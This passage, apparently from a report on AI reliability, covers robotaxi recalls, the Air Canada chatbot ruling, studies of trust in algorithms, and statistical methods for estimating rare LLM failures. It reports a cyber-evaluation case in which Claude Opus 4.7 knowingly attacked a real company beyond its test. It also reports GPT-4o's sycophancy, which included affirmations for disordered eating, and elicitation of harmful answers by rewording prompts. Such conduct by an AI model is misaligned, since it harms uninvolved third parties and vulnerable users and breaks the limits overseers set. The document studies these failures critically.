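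The rest of a driving system can also compensate for perception errors. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) describes earlier work in which attacks made a component miss its target more than 70% of the time but didn't affect a full system with tracking, planning and control. It also describes a counterexample, in which patches on the road surface made an automated lane-centring system leave its lane before a driver could have reacted.

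Some newer systems use a single network to turn camera images into a planned path. *Off the Rails* (2026) tested patches on four such planners, using recorded drives. On one drive, a patch optimised to cause collisions succeeded against all four, while a patch with a random texture left collision rates unchanged. Across all the drives, one planner's performance dropped by at most 3.3%. That planner did much worse when the attack altered pixels directly, so it probably resisted the patches more because physical attacks are limited than because it is robust.

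Printed patches can still defeat current object detectors. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers used a phone to film a pedestrian from inside an approaching car. A detector found the pedestrian with over 90% confidence when they held a blank sheet of paper, but missed them completely when the sheet carried an adversarial patch. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) also claims that its patches still work after being printed and filmed. The phone test ran a detector on video, under conditions that the researchers admit were hard to control. It doesn't show that a car with several cameras, other sensors and object tracking would have failed to brake.

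### Edge cases without an attacker

The best-documented recent edge case on the road involves school buses. US drivers must generally stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm. In 2025, robotaxis from Alphabet-owned Waymo sometimes stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the failure in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a filing with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator.

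The cars detected the buses and slowed down or stopped for them. But the software also had a feature that moves a robotaxi out of the way of priority vehicles, including school buses. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. With the new predictions, the software sometimes treated the waiting robotaxi as blocking the bus and drove it past to clear the way. The feature had not caused this before the release.

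Waymo traced the first known case of one of its cars passing a stopped school bus to 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November it installed corrected software on all 3,067 affected vehicles, and in December it filed the recall. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions. Waymo says its cars safely handle thousands of encounters with school buses a week. Assuming at least 2,000 a week, 12 citations in about seven weeks is fewer than one per 1,000 encounters. The true failure rate was probably higher, since many violations don't lead to a citation. Regulators had opened an investigation in October after a media report. NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025) reports that the regulators thought other such incidents were likely, partly because the fleet was driving 2 million miles a week.

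The violations continued after the update. Blad's *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 of them by late January 2026. At least one had a different immediate cause. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account from the NTSB, the US accident investigator, describes a robotaxi that stopped for a bus on 12 January and asked a remote worker whether the bus's signals were active. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms.

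NHTSA has since opened an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate. The inquiry covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents it is examining happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March 2026. A company can update a whole fleet in under two weeks, which is impossible with human drivers, but the update fixes only the causes that its engineers have found.

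On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo robotaxi came to an impassable flooded stretch of a road with a 40 mph limit. The Los Angeles Times' *Waymo recalls thousands of its driverless cars* (2026) describes a defect in which the software could slow the car and then drive it into the water. The slowing suggests that the software had detected a hazard but wasn't stopping the car for it. Waymo recalled 3,791 vehicles. According to NHTSA, it updated its maps and tightened the weather limits on where its cars operate as a temporary measure while it worked on a full remedy.

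The most serious of these cases happened in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The robotaxi braked but struck her and stopped with her underneath. Its software detected a collision but classified it as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over out of traffic and dragged her about 20 feet.

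Pulling over is sensible after most minor collisions, but here the software had not correctly located the pedestrian. Cruise recalled 950 vehicles that November and changed the software so that a car would stay where it was after a crash like this one. The company estimated that, without the change, a similar failure with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one failure every 10 million miles, a million-mile road test would miss it about 90% of the time.

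### Why road testing alone cannot settle the question

Deaths are rare even with human drivers, so measuring a self-driving car's fatality rate takes a great deal of driving. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND report, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatality rate was no higher than the US rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need 12.5 years to cover that distance.

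Showing that a fleet is 20% safer takes far more driving. In 11 billion miles, human drivers would cause about 120 deaths and the safer fleet about 96. The fleet's count would typically vary by about 10 through chance alone, so a gap of 24 is only just large enough to detect reliably. The last column of the table gives the distance at which a test with 95% confidence has an 80% chance of detecting the improvement.

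| Outcome | Human rate per 100 million miles | Miles without any, to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injuries | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
| Reported crashes | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

By May 2026, Waymo was reporting data from 170 million driverless miles. At RAND's rate, human drivers would cause about 1.9 deaths over that distance, with about a 16% chance of causing none. Even a record of no deaths would therefore not show that the cars cause fewer deaths than human drivers. A very large improvement would be easier to demonstrate than the 20% improvement RAND considered. A fleet that cut deaths by 90% would have about a three-in-four chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. At 2 million miles a week, Waymo would reach that distance in about a year.

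Injury crashes are now common enough to compare Waymo's rate with that of human drivers. Waymo claims its cars have 91% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the cities where it operates, and 92% fewer crashes that injure pedestrians. NPR notes that independent analyses by *Ars Technica* and the newsletter *Understanding AI* support the company's claim that its cars are safer. A difference this large is unlikely to be due to chance, but part of it could come from failing to match human drivers to the same kinds of street, weather and time of day.

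Comparisons between self-driving cars and human drivers also depend on which human driver is chosen. In January 2026, a Waymo car hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo said the car braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph, and that according to its model a fully attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph. The model puts the human in the same situation as the car, but a careful driver might have been going more slowly before the child appeared. NHTSA is investigating whether the car was cautious enough given the school and the children nearby.

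Crash comparisons also leave out dangerous behaviour that causes no collisions, such as the illegal passes of school buses. The 170 million miles cover many versions of the software. The August 2025 release introduced a failure after the system had already driven about 100 million miles, so those earlier miles could not have revealed it. A company that relied on road testing alone would have to start counting miles again after every important update.

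### Whether deliberate attacks are a minor risk

So far, the documented harm on the road has come overwhelmingly from accidents and edge cases rather than deliberate attacks. In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most organisations don't need models that resist adversarial attacks, because an attacker usually has an easier way to reach the same goal. Their case studies don't include cars, but the same reasoning applies, because someone who wants drivers to miss a stop sign can cover it or take it down instead of putting adversarial stickers on it. They also cite tests in which attackers with partial knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

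They support the argument with a simple calculation. Suppose a share p of inputs are attacks. An ordinary model has accuracy A on other inputs, but every attack fools it. Attacks never fool a robust model, but its accuracy is lower by z. If all errors are equally harmful, the robust model is better only when z is less than A × p. If one sign in a million carries an attack and A is 95%, the robust model is better only if its lower accuracy loses fewer than about one correct answer in a million. Even if an error under attack is 1,000 times as harmful, the limit is only about one in a thousand.

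Kevin Eykholt, lead author on the sticker experiments, later argued with Ahmed and other colleagues in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) that attack papers often assume unrealistic access to a model and ignore the larger system around it. The commercial car tests support the second point, because the cars' memory for signs blocks many attacks without making the vision model itself more robust.

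The case for taking attacks seriously is based on what could happen rather than on what has happened. Wang and colleagues tested four cars, and one missed the stop sign in every run of two attacks. A sticker left in place can affect every passing car of that model. Attackers can also choose the junction and time of day that make an error most dangerous. The share p in the calculation is a guess about how people will behave, and it could rise quickly if someone published a pattern that worked on a popular car. Raff and colleagues themselves make an exception for targets that hostile states might attack.

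Making vision models resistant to adversarial patches would not have prevented the school-bus recall, because those cars had recognised the buses and stopped. The evidence favours fixing edge cases first. It is a much weaker guide to the worst case, because miles driven with hardly any attackers on the road can't show how a fleet would cope with a determined attacker.

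## How rare failures harm users and damage trust

A robotaxi that drives into floodwater does damage directly, but a chatbot's wrong answer usually does harm only after someone acts on it, for example by following bad medical advice or making a decision that loses money. A failure can also leave other people with too little confidence in the system, so that they give up a tool that would have served them well, or with too much, so that they keep acting on answers they haven't checked.

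### A wrong answer about a refund

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight to Toronto. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, describes how Moffatt asked the site's chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the discount within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets for about C$1,640 and applied for the discount within a week, but Air Canada refused it.

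Nothing in the reply looked wrong, and Moffatt learned of the mistake only after paying. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. The ruling also doesn't establish how often the error occurred. If the chatbot gave everyone the same reply, the elicitation probability for this question was 100%, even if the overall failure rate was tiny because few customers asked it.

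### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, sycophantic, or too eager to please. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* relays an example from Bloomberg in which someone pretending to have an eating disorder told ChatGPT they were embracing hunger pangs and dizziness, and asked for affirmations to celebrate this. ChatGPT wrote several, including one about "the clean burn of hunger".

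During training, OpenAI scores a model's answers and adjusts the model towards higher-scoring ones. The update added a score based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI thinks this and other changes, which had each looked beneficial alone, together weakened the main score that had limited sycophancy. The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update anyway and withdrew it within days.

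Excessive praise for a dull business plan does little harm, but the same tendency can be dangerous when the user has an eating disorder and is starving. User ratings are a poor way to detect this because the person at risk may be pleased with the answer. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week. If one in 100,000 of them had been in a crisis that flattery could worsen, 5,000 people would have been at risk. The actual harm is unknown, because OpenAI's account identifies no specific injury and the eating-disorder example came from a test.

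### A fictional company with a real name

Irregular, an Israeli company, tests AI models for security risks. In one test, an agent had to break into a fictional company inside a simulation meant to be closed, but the test machines were connected to the internet by mistake. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that the fictional company's name also matched a real web domain. Irregular normally checks for such overlaps but missed this little-known domain.

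Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes four runs in which Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. Anthropic had told the model that it had no internet access. The model obtained login credentials and access to a database containing several hundred rows of live company data. In all four runs, it eventually identified the system as real in its written reasoning but carried on. In two of them, it reasoned that the real company must be part of the exercise. OpenAI (2026) reports that one of its models also attacked a real website because of a coincidence of names in a test from Irregular.

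Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs, so these four were about one in 35,000. That figure is a poor estimate of how often an agent would make this mistake when a name clash occurs, because the review covered many other tests. The incident is also weak evidence about the risk from ordinary use, because Anthropic ran the models without its public products' safeguards, which it claims would have blocked the attacks.

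The company the agents attacked had no part in the test. Anthropic's review also found that its models had broken into two other organisations during different tests. Anthropic had reached two of the three victims by the time of its statement. Neither had noticed anything, so counting complaints would have missed these failures.

### How people react when an algorithm errs

The best-known research on losing trust in algorithms, *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), predates today's chatbots. It reports five experiments with 2,367 participants in total. In one, people acted as admissions officers and predicted how real business-school students had ranked in their class. Some first made 15 practice predictions, some saw a statistical model's predictions and some did both, with the true result shown each time. A control group did neither. Everyone then chose whether their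 own predictions or the model's would determine their bonus, which was $1 for each of ten students predicted to within 5 percentiles.

The model was more accurate than the human forecasters in all five experiments. Four of the experiments compared people who had seen the model's results with people who hadn't, and those who had seen them were less likely to bet on the model. Among participants who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Even these participants chose it less often than people who had never seen it perform, though the difference was not statistically significant in one of the four experiments.

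Participants also rated their confidence from 1 to 5. The table compares the control group with people who had seen only the model's results or only the human's.

| Task and human forecaster | Confidence in the model, control → results seen | Confidence in the human, control → results seen |
|---|---|---|
| Student success, participant | 3.04 → 2.49 | 2.70 → 2.47 |
| Air travel by US state, participant | 3.40 → 3.34 | 2.85 → 2.90 |
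| Air travel, larger repeat | 3.75 → 3.34 | 2.92 → 2.78 |
| Student success, another person | 3.30 → 2.86 | 3.11 → 2.79 |

When Dietvorst and colleagues pooled all the groups, they found that seeing the model perform lowered confidence in it significantly in all four experiments, while seeing the human perform lowered confidence in the human significantly only in the fourth experiment.

Some of the lost confidence was justified. In the larger air-travel experiment, the control group expected the model to rank about 30 of the 50 states exactly, but it got only 6 right. People who had seen its results still expected about 15. Expectations of the human forecaster also roughly halved, from 17 states to 8, so on this measure people did not judge the model more harshly. Their mistake was to prefer the human forecaster, who got only about 2 states right.

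In seven preregistered studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people avoid algorithms that err because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from mistakes. This fits the earlier experiments, whose participants rated humans as better at learning from mistakes. In a follow-up, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could adjust its forecasts slightly.

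### When users cannot see the errors

An error can reduce people's confidence only if they notice it. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this with language models in four preregistered experiments. Participants answered 30 two-option reasoning questions, discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each, and could then change their answers. The researchers instructed some AI assistants to argue for correct answers and others to argue for wrong ones.

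| Assistant's earlier advice | Participants persuaded, with feedback | Participants persuaded, without feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

When participants learned the right answer after each conversation, they soon stopped trusting the bad assistant. Without this feedback, they never learned to tell it from the good one. In another experiment with feedback, participants followed AI advisers 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This result is hard to reconcile with a general aversion to algorithms, although a chatbot that gives arguments for its advice is very different from a statistical model that produces a number.

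The researchers chose difficult questions, and people in a preliminary study got 47% right, slightly worse than guessing. Following advice is more reasonable in that situation than when someone already knows the answer. In the experiments, flattery was the tactic most closely associated with successful persuasion. This makes a sycophantic model more worrying, because it may win people's trust while giving them bad advice.

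Rare failures are even harder for users to learn from than the constant errors in these experiments. If a model errs once in 10,000 answers, someone who checks 100 of them has a 99% chance of finding no mistake (0.9999¹⁰⁰). That person will reasonably conclude that the model is reliable, and may stop checking before it gives a wrong answer.

Even people who notice errors may not lose much trust in a system. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, a 2025 qualitative study, asked people how made-up answers from language models had affected their trust. About half (49%) reported no change, 20% a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss. Some in the last group apparently hadn't known about the problem until the survey showed them an example. These self-reports may not match people's behaviour, as one participant had become more suspicious of ChatGPT but hadn't used it any less.

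### Whether strange errors cost more trust

People usually judge someone's ability from the pattern of their mistakes. A colleague who gets a hard calculus problem wrong can probably still add up a bill. Language models can break this pattern by failing at easy tasks, as Claude Haiku 4.5 did when it rejected 5 + 8 = 13. After an error like that, a user can't easily predict what the model will get wrong next and might reasonably stop trusting it with anything.

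*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) describes an experiment that varied whether an AI tool made its errors on easier or harder tasks. Errors on easy tasks seemed less humanlike, but reliance did not differ significantly between the two conditions, as the researchers had expected it to. There was some evidence that people's expectations of the tool's performance changed depending on whether the errors were on easier or harder tasks. An exploratory analysis found the effect mainly among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI.

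The evidence so far doesn't support the claim that strange errors make people rely on a system less. But one experiment could easily miss a modest effect, and errors on easy tasks are only one kind of strange error. If the result holds up, it isn't reassuring, because people would keep relying on a tool whose mistakes they can't anticipate.

### Why a viral failure is weak evidence

In May 2024, screenshots of bad answers from Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, spread widely on social media. The best-known answer was to "How many rocks should I eat?" In its response, *AI Overviews*, Google explained that practically nobody had asked this before and that one of the few web pages on the subject was satire. Google also said that many of the screenshots were fake.

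A viral failure shows that a system can fail in a particular way but reveals little about how often it fails. Suppose two systems each answer a billion queries. The first fails once in 1,000 queries, producing about a million failures, and the second fails once in 10 million, producing about 100. If someone notices one of those 100 and it is widely shared, the second system will have a viral failure too, so a single viral failure does little to distinguish between the two systems.

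A failure that a user experiences personally is much stronger evidence. In ten queries, the chance of at least one failure is about 1% for the less reliable system and one in a million for the more reliable one, so a user is about 10,000 times more likely to see a failure with the less reliable system. The participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments had good reason to take the model's errors seriously, but they should have given the human's larger errors at least as much weight.

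Google said it had found policy violations, such as harmful or obscene content, on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an AI Overview. An answer can be wrong without breaking a content policy, so this figure is not an error rate. Because Google counted unique queries, a question typed by a million people probably counts only once. Google claimed the summaries were about as accurate as its older highlighted search results, but gave no accuracy figure for either.

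Humans make mistakes too. The Air Canada ruling contains two addition errors that each reduced Moffatt's damages by C$10. The tribunal awarded C$650.88, but by its own figures the amount should have been C$670.88. Abandoning a system after one failure can leave people worse off if they turn to something less accurate.

After the ridicule, AI Overviews appeared on 11% of searches, down from 27% at launch, according to an estimate by the search-marketing firm BrightEdge cited in Tom's Guide's *It looks like Google is backpedalling on AI Overviews in Search results*. Google had announced new restrictions on when they appear, so the drop alone doesn't show whether people had lost trust in them.

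### What the failure rate leaves out

A system that fails less often than the alternative can still do more harm, because failures differ in severity. If one tool makes an error once in 100 queries and each error costs $10, the expected loss is 10 cents per query. If another makes an error once in 10,000 queries and each error costs $10,000, the expected loss is $1 per query, which is ten times as much even though the tool fails a hundred times less often.

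Predictability also matters, because people can guard against failures they can anticipate. Suppose ten answers in 1,000 are wrong. If all ten come from a recognisable group of 50 difficult questions, a user can catch them by checking those 50 answers. If they could be anywhere, the user has to check all 1,000, which may take longer than doing the work without the tool.

The average also doesn't show who gets hurt. The company that Claude attacked gained nothing from the test and had no chance to refuse the risk, so comparing the system with a human doing the same job doesn't answer the company's objection.

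### Who bears legal responsibility

The Air Canada case shows how existing law can apply to a chatbot's mistake. To succeed, Moffatt had to establish five things:

- Air Canada owed its customer a duty of care.
- The information was untrue or misleading.
- The airline had been negligent in giving it.
- Moffatt had reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance had caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and rejected the idea. The chatbot was part of the airline's website, and customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. Air Canada had to pay C$812.02, including interest and fees.

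The legal commentary *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) calls the decision an incremental development, since earlier law had dealt with companies' liability for pre-programmed tools. Business Law Today points out that the decision came from a tribunal, not a court. The decision also leaves open whether a company can avoid liability through its terms and conditions. Air Canada tried to rely on its contract but never gave the tribunal the relevant terms.

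This reasoning is hard to apply to the other failures. An answer that encourages someone's worst impulse may contain no false statement, and it can be hard to prove that the answer caused an injury. The company attacked in Irregular's test hadn't relied on any statement, so it would need a different legal basis for a claim. OpenAI accepted responsibility for releasing the GPT-4o update, and Anthropic said it was approaching the fixes as if it alone were responsible, but neither statement is a finding of legal liability.

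Carmakers already work under more specific rules, which is why Waymo and Cruise filed recalls with the US road-safety regulator. In the Israeli newspaper Globes, the AI consultant Uri Eliabayev called for a legal duty to report incidents like those in the security tests, because the public may otherwise never hear of them. Without such reports, victims who haven't noticed an intrusion can't seek compensation. Even Moffatt, who knew about the error from the start of the dispute and had a screenshot to prove it, waited about 15 months for a ruling.

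## Estimating the probability of a failure too rare to observe

Deciding whether a rare failure is acceptable requires knowing roughly how rare it is. A rate of one harmful answer in 10,000 may call for very different precautions than a rate of one in a billion, but a test of a few hundred answers will usually find no harmful ones at either rate.

### Why plain sampling fails

The simplest estimate of a failure probability p is the fraction of n random samples that fail, but this can't be close to p when n is much smaller than 1/p. If p is one in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴, 500 samples contain no failures 95% of the time (0.9999⁵⁰⁰), and the estimate is zero. Otherwise, the estimate is at least one in 500, which is 20 times too high.

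Taking more samples helps only slowly. The standard error of the estimate is √(p(1 − p)/n). Divided by p, this gives a relative error of about 1/√(np) when p is small, so the error depends on the expected number of failures, np. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, which takes a million samples when p is 10⁻⁴:

| Samples | Chance of seeing no failures | Relative error |
|---|---|---|
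| 500 | 95% | 447% |
| 10,000 | 37% | 100% |
| 100,000 | 0.005% | 32% |
| 1 million | practically zero | 10% |

Kim and colleagues say that estimating a failure rate of 10⁻⁵ (99.999% accuracy) requires ten million samples. The rule of three works with far fewer samples but gives only an upper bound.

Better methods sample mostly where failures are common and then correct for the oversampling. Researchers have used them to estimate either the elicitation probability of a fixed query or the failure rate over a stated distribution of queries.

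### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws from a distribution in which failures are common and gives each sample a weight to correct for the change. For a fixed query, let p(x) be the probability that the model being tested writes the answer x. Let q(x) be the probability that a shifted version of the model, altered to fail more often, writes the same answer. Let h(x) be 1 if the answer is a failure and 0 if it isn't. After drawing k answers x₁, x₂, …, xₖ from the shifted model, the estimate is

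(1/k) Σ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ).

The ratio p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ) is the weight. If the shifted model produces an answer 2,000 times as often as the original, that answer gets a weight of 1/2,000. This weight cancels the extra frequency, so the estimate is correct on average, provided the shifted model can produce every failing answer that the original can.

Suppose 100 of 500 answers (20%) from the shifted model are failures, and the average weight of these failures is 5 × 10⁻⁴. The other 400 answers count as zero, so the estimated probability is 0.2 × 5 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁴. If all 100 failures had the same weight, the relative error would be about 9%. Plain sampling would need about 1.25 million answers to reach the same relative error.

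In practice, the weights are far from equal. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its weight is a product of one ratio per token. If these ratios typically differ from 1 by about 10% in either direction, the weights of 400-token answers typically vary by a factor of about seven in either direction (e^(0.1 × √400) = e² ≈ 7.4). A few answers with large weights then dominate the total, so 500 samples provide much less information than 500 equally weighted samples would.

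A worse problem arises when the shifted model rarely produces one kind of failure. Suppose a model insults the user in one answer in 20,000 and invents a quotation in another one in 20,000, so its true failure probability is 10⁻⁴. The shifted model often insults the user but invents a quotation only once in 100,000 answers. In 99.5% of 500-sample runs, no invented quotation will appear, and the estimate will be about half the true value, with no sign that anything is missing. In the remaining 0.5%, a single invented quotation with a weight of 5 adds 0.01 to the estimate, making it about 100 times too high, which is why the average over many runs is still correct.

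### Harmful answers to a fixed request

Angell and colleagues used importance sampling to reduce the number of answers needed for the repeated-sampling experiment described earlier, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of requests when each was tried 10,000 times. That experiment required more than three million answers from each of five open models.

The researchers made the shifted models by changing a model's internal activations as it writes, which makes harmful answers more likely without retraining. A stronger shift produces more failures but also makes the importance weights more variable. To limit this, they could blend the two models' probabilities at every token. If the original model supplies half of the blend, the ratio of its probability to the blend's can't exceed 2 for any token. An automatic search on a tenth of the requests chose the settings expected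 to give the least variable estimates.

The estimates from 500 to 1,000 weighted samples generally matched those from 10,000 plain samples, which is 10 to 20 times as many. But this is weak evidence of accuracy for the rarest failures, because the plain estimates are also very uncertain. If one of 10,000 plain samples is a failure, the 95% confidence interval for the failure probability runs from about 2.5 in a million to 560 in a million. The comparison also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no failures, where a better method is most needed.

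The method also worked for failures on harmless questions. Angell and colleagues used 20 leading questions that might draw out sycophancy and 20 that might draw out invented facts. On both models they tested, importance sampling was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for the rarer failures.

Repeated sampling can also change which model looks safer. With few samples per request, Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to fewer requests than Qwen2.5-7B, but the order reversed after about 1,000 samples. A developer who compared the models on one answer per request could therefore choose the one that is less safe under repeated attempts.

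Angell and colleagues tested how much the wording matters by having xAI's Grok-3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated probability of a harmful answer often changed by several orders of magnitude with the wording. For 100 requests, they then picked the rewording with the highest estimate and drew 100 plain samples. The table shows the share of requests that led to at least one harmful answer.

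| Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

These plain samples confirm that the high estimates weren't just noise. But they describe the worst rewording, and a typical one would cause the failure less often. Some rewordings also left out a detail, such as a stated intention to trick someone, that might have prompted the model to refuse.

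The lowest estimates are much harder to trust. For one request, the estimated probability in Phi-4 was 5 × 10⁻¹² with the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ with the worst rewording. Nobody can check the lower figure by plain sampling. It could be right, or the shifted model could have missed the original model's most likely way of failing, as in the example of the invented quotations.

Other methods also start from a version of the model that fails more often. *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30 fewer rollouts* measures how often interpolated models fail at different blend settings and extrapolates to the original model. If the failure rate were 10% at a setting of 0.6 and 1% at 0.4, a straight line on a logarithmic scale would predict 10⁻⁴ at 0, the original model. This method avoids weighting the samples, but the straight-line relationship is an empirical finding that may not hold in other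 cases.

In *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, Dorman (2026) uses a different method that moves step by step from one complete answer to another so that rare kinds of answer come up more often. Dorman claims a 10⁸-fold improvement over direct sampling. According to Angell and colleagues, however, the experiments mainly measured the readability of text from a model trained on simple stories, and readability is much easier to score than harm.

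### Learning which questions cause failures

When the queries vary, the sampling distribution can favour the questions that a model finds hard. The difficulty is finding out which ones those are. Kim and colleagues did this for school arithmetic with the cross-entropy method, using the templates in which a single fraction, 2/7, accounted for about 82% of one model's failures. Each template has slots for names and numbers, and every combination of values is equally likely at first. The method then proceeds as follows:

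1. Draw a batch of problems and have the model answer each one several times. Count a failure if the majority vote is wrong.
2. For each slot, calculate how often each value occurs among the failures, using weights to correct for any values that the current distribution favours.
3. Move the slot's probabilities a tenth of the way towards these shares.
4. Repeat for ten rounds.
5. Mix in some of the original distribution, so that every problem can still come up.
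6. Estimate the failure rate by importance sampling, with the original probability of each problem divided by its new probability as the weight.

Suppose a slot has ten equally likely values and 82% of failures involve the same one. That value's probability rises from 10% to about 17% after one round (0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 82%) and to about 57% after ten. The method is named after the measure it minimises, which compares the learned distribution with an ideal one containing only failures. If each problem either always failed or never did, every sample from the ideal distribution would have the same weight, so one sample would be enough to estimate the failure probability. But building that distribution would require knowing all the failures in advance.

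Even when failures are strongly concentrated, sampling from the new distribution may save only a modest amount of work. If the overall failure rate in the example is 0.1%, problems with the troublesome value fail only 0.82% of the time, so most samples still aren't failures. The remaining 18% of failures come from problems that the new distribution draws less often, and they carry larger weights. If the original distribution makes up 10% of the final mixture, the method needs about half as many problems as uniform sampling for the same precision.

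In most of Kim and colleagues' tests, on up to nine templates per model, the method reduced the number of inferences needed by more than a factor of two, but the reductions ranged from none to a factor of 156. The largest was for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one template, with a vote among 16 answers. With a vote among only four, the reduction on the same template was a factor of 1.06. The method is better suited to a system that votes among several answers than to an ordinary chatbot that answers once, because voting filters out one-off mistakes. In these figures, each vote counts as one inference, although it takes many answers.

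The relative standard error was mostly around 1%, small enough to distinguish models that look equally good on an ordinary benchmark. On one template, gpt-oss-20b failed on 0.0254% of problems, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on 0.0328% and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 0.0614%. These rates are much higher than the 0.001% failure rate that the paper's title, *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, implies.

For templates on which a model never failed, Kim and colleagues give an upper bound of 0.00053% on the failure rate, which would meet the five-nines standard. But to save money, they drew the votes at random from 16 to 40 stored answers per problem, so the bound depends on how well those answers represent what the model would write if asked again.

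The method also has trouble getting started when failures are very rare, because the sampling distribution doesn't change after a batch with no failures. At a true failure rate of 10⁻⁵, a batch of 10,000 problems has a less than 10% chance of containing a failure, so the method may sample almost at random for all ten rounds.

It also learns each slot separately. If a model fails on 3 × 7 and 5 × 9 but not on 3 × 9 or 5 × 7, the learned distribution will favour all four products, and about half of the samples from these four will be wasted on products the model gets right.

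### Reaching a rare failure in stages

Subset simulation can get started without seeing a failure, as long as the failure comes in degrees. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, used it in a system called RareTrap to study answers that are far too long or endlessly repetitive, which waste computing power. An answer of 20,000 tokens may be rare, but a tenth of all answers are always longer than the other nine-tenths, and the method uses these as a first step. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6, with reasoning effort set to high, it worked like this:

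1. RareTrap sent 1,000 random prompts. The longest tenth of the answers had at least 878 tokens.
2. It kept the 100 prompts behind those answers and made small random changes to them, accepting a changed prompt only if the answer still had at least 878 tokens. This gave a new set of 1,000, in which the longest tenth had at least 1,719 tokens.
3. It repeated the process from the new top tenth and reached a threshold of 8,118 tokens.
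4. In the last set of 1,000, 33.5% of the answers reached 20,000 tokens.

Every answer that passes one threshold has also passed all the earlier ones, so the events are nested. If F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ are the events of passing each threshold, the probability of passing the last one is

P(Fₘ) = P(F₁) × P(F₂ | F₁) × … × P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁),

where P(F₂ | F₁) is the chance of passing the second threshold given that the answer passed the first. For Claude, the result is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 3.35 × 10⁻⁴. The procedure took 3,700 evaluations, from which plain sampling would have produced about one answer of that length. The samples within each set are related to one another, because they come from the same few prompts and an unsuccessful change leaves the earlier prompt in place, so a thousand of them contain less information than a thousand independent ones.

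Eshra and colleagues represent each prompt as a list of 200 random numbers drawn from bell curves, which makes small changes to the prompt possible. A fixed formula turns the list into 40 tokens from the vocabulary of a second, usually small, model called the surrogate. The formula does not ensure that the tokens form a sentence. The target model receives them as text in an ordinary query, so the method works on commercial models with secret weights.

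The resulting probabilities depend heavily on the surrogate:

| Model | Chance of at least 20,000 tokens, model as its own surrogate | Chance with Qwen3-0.6B as surrogate |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning | 100% | 100% |
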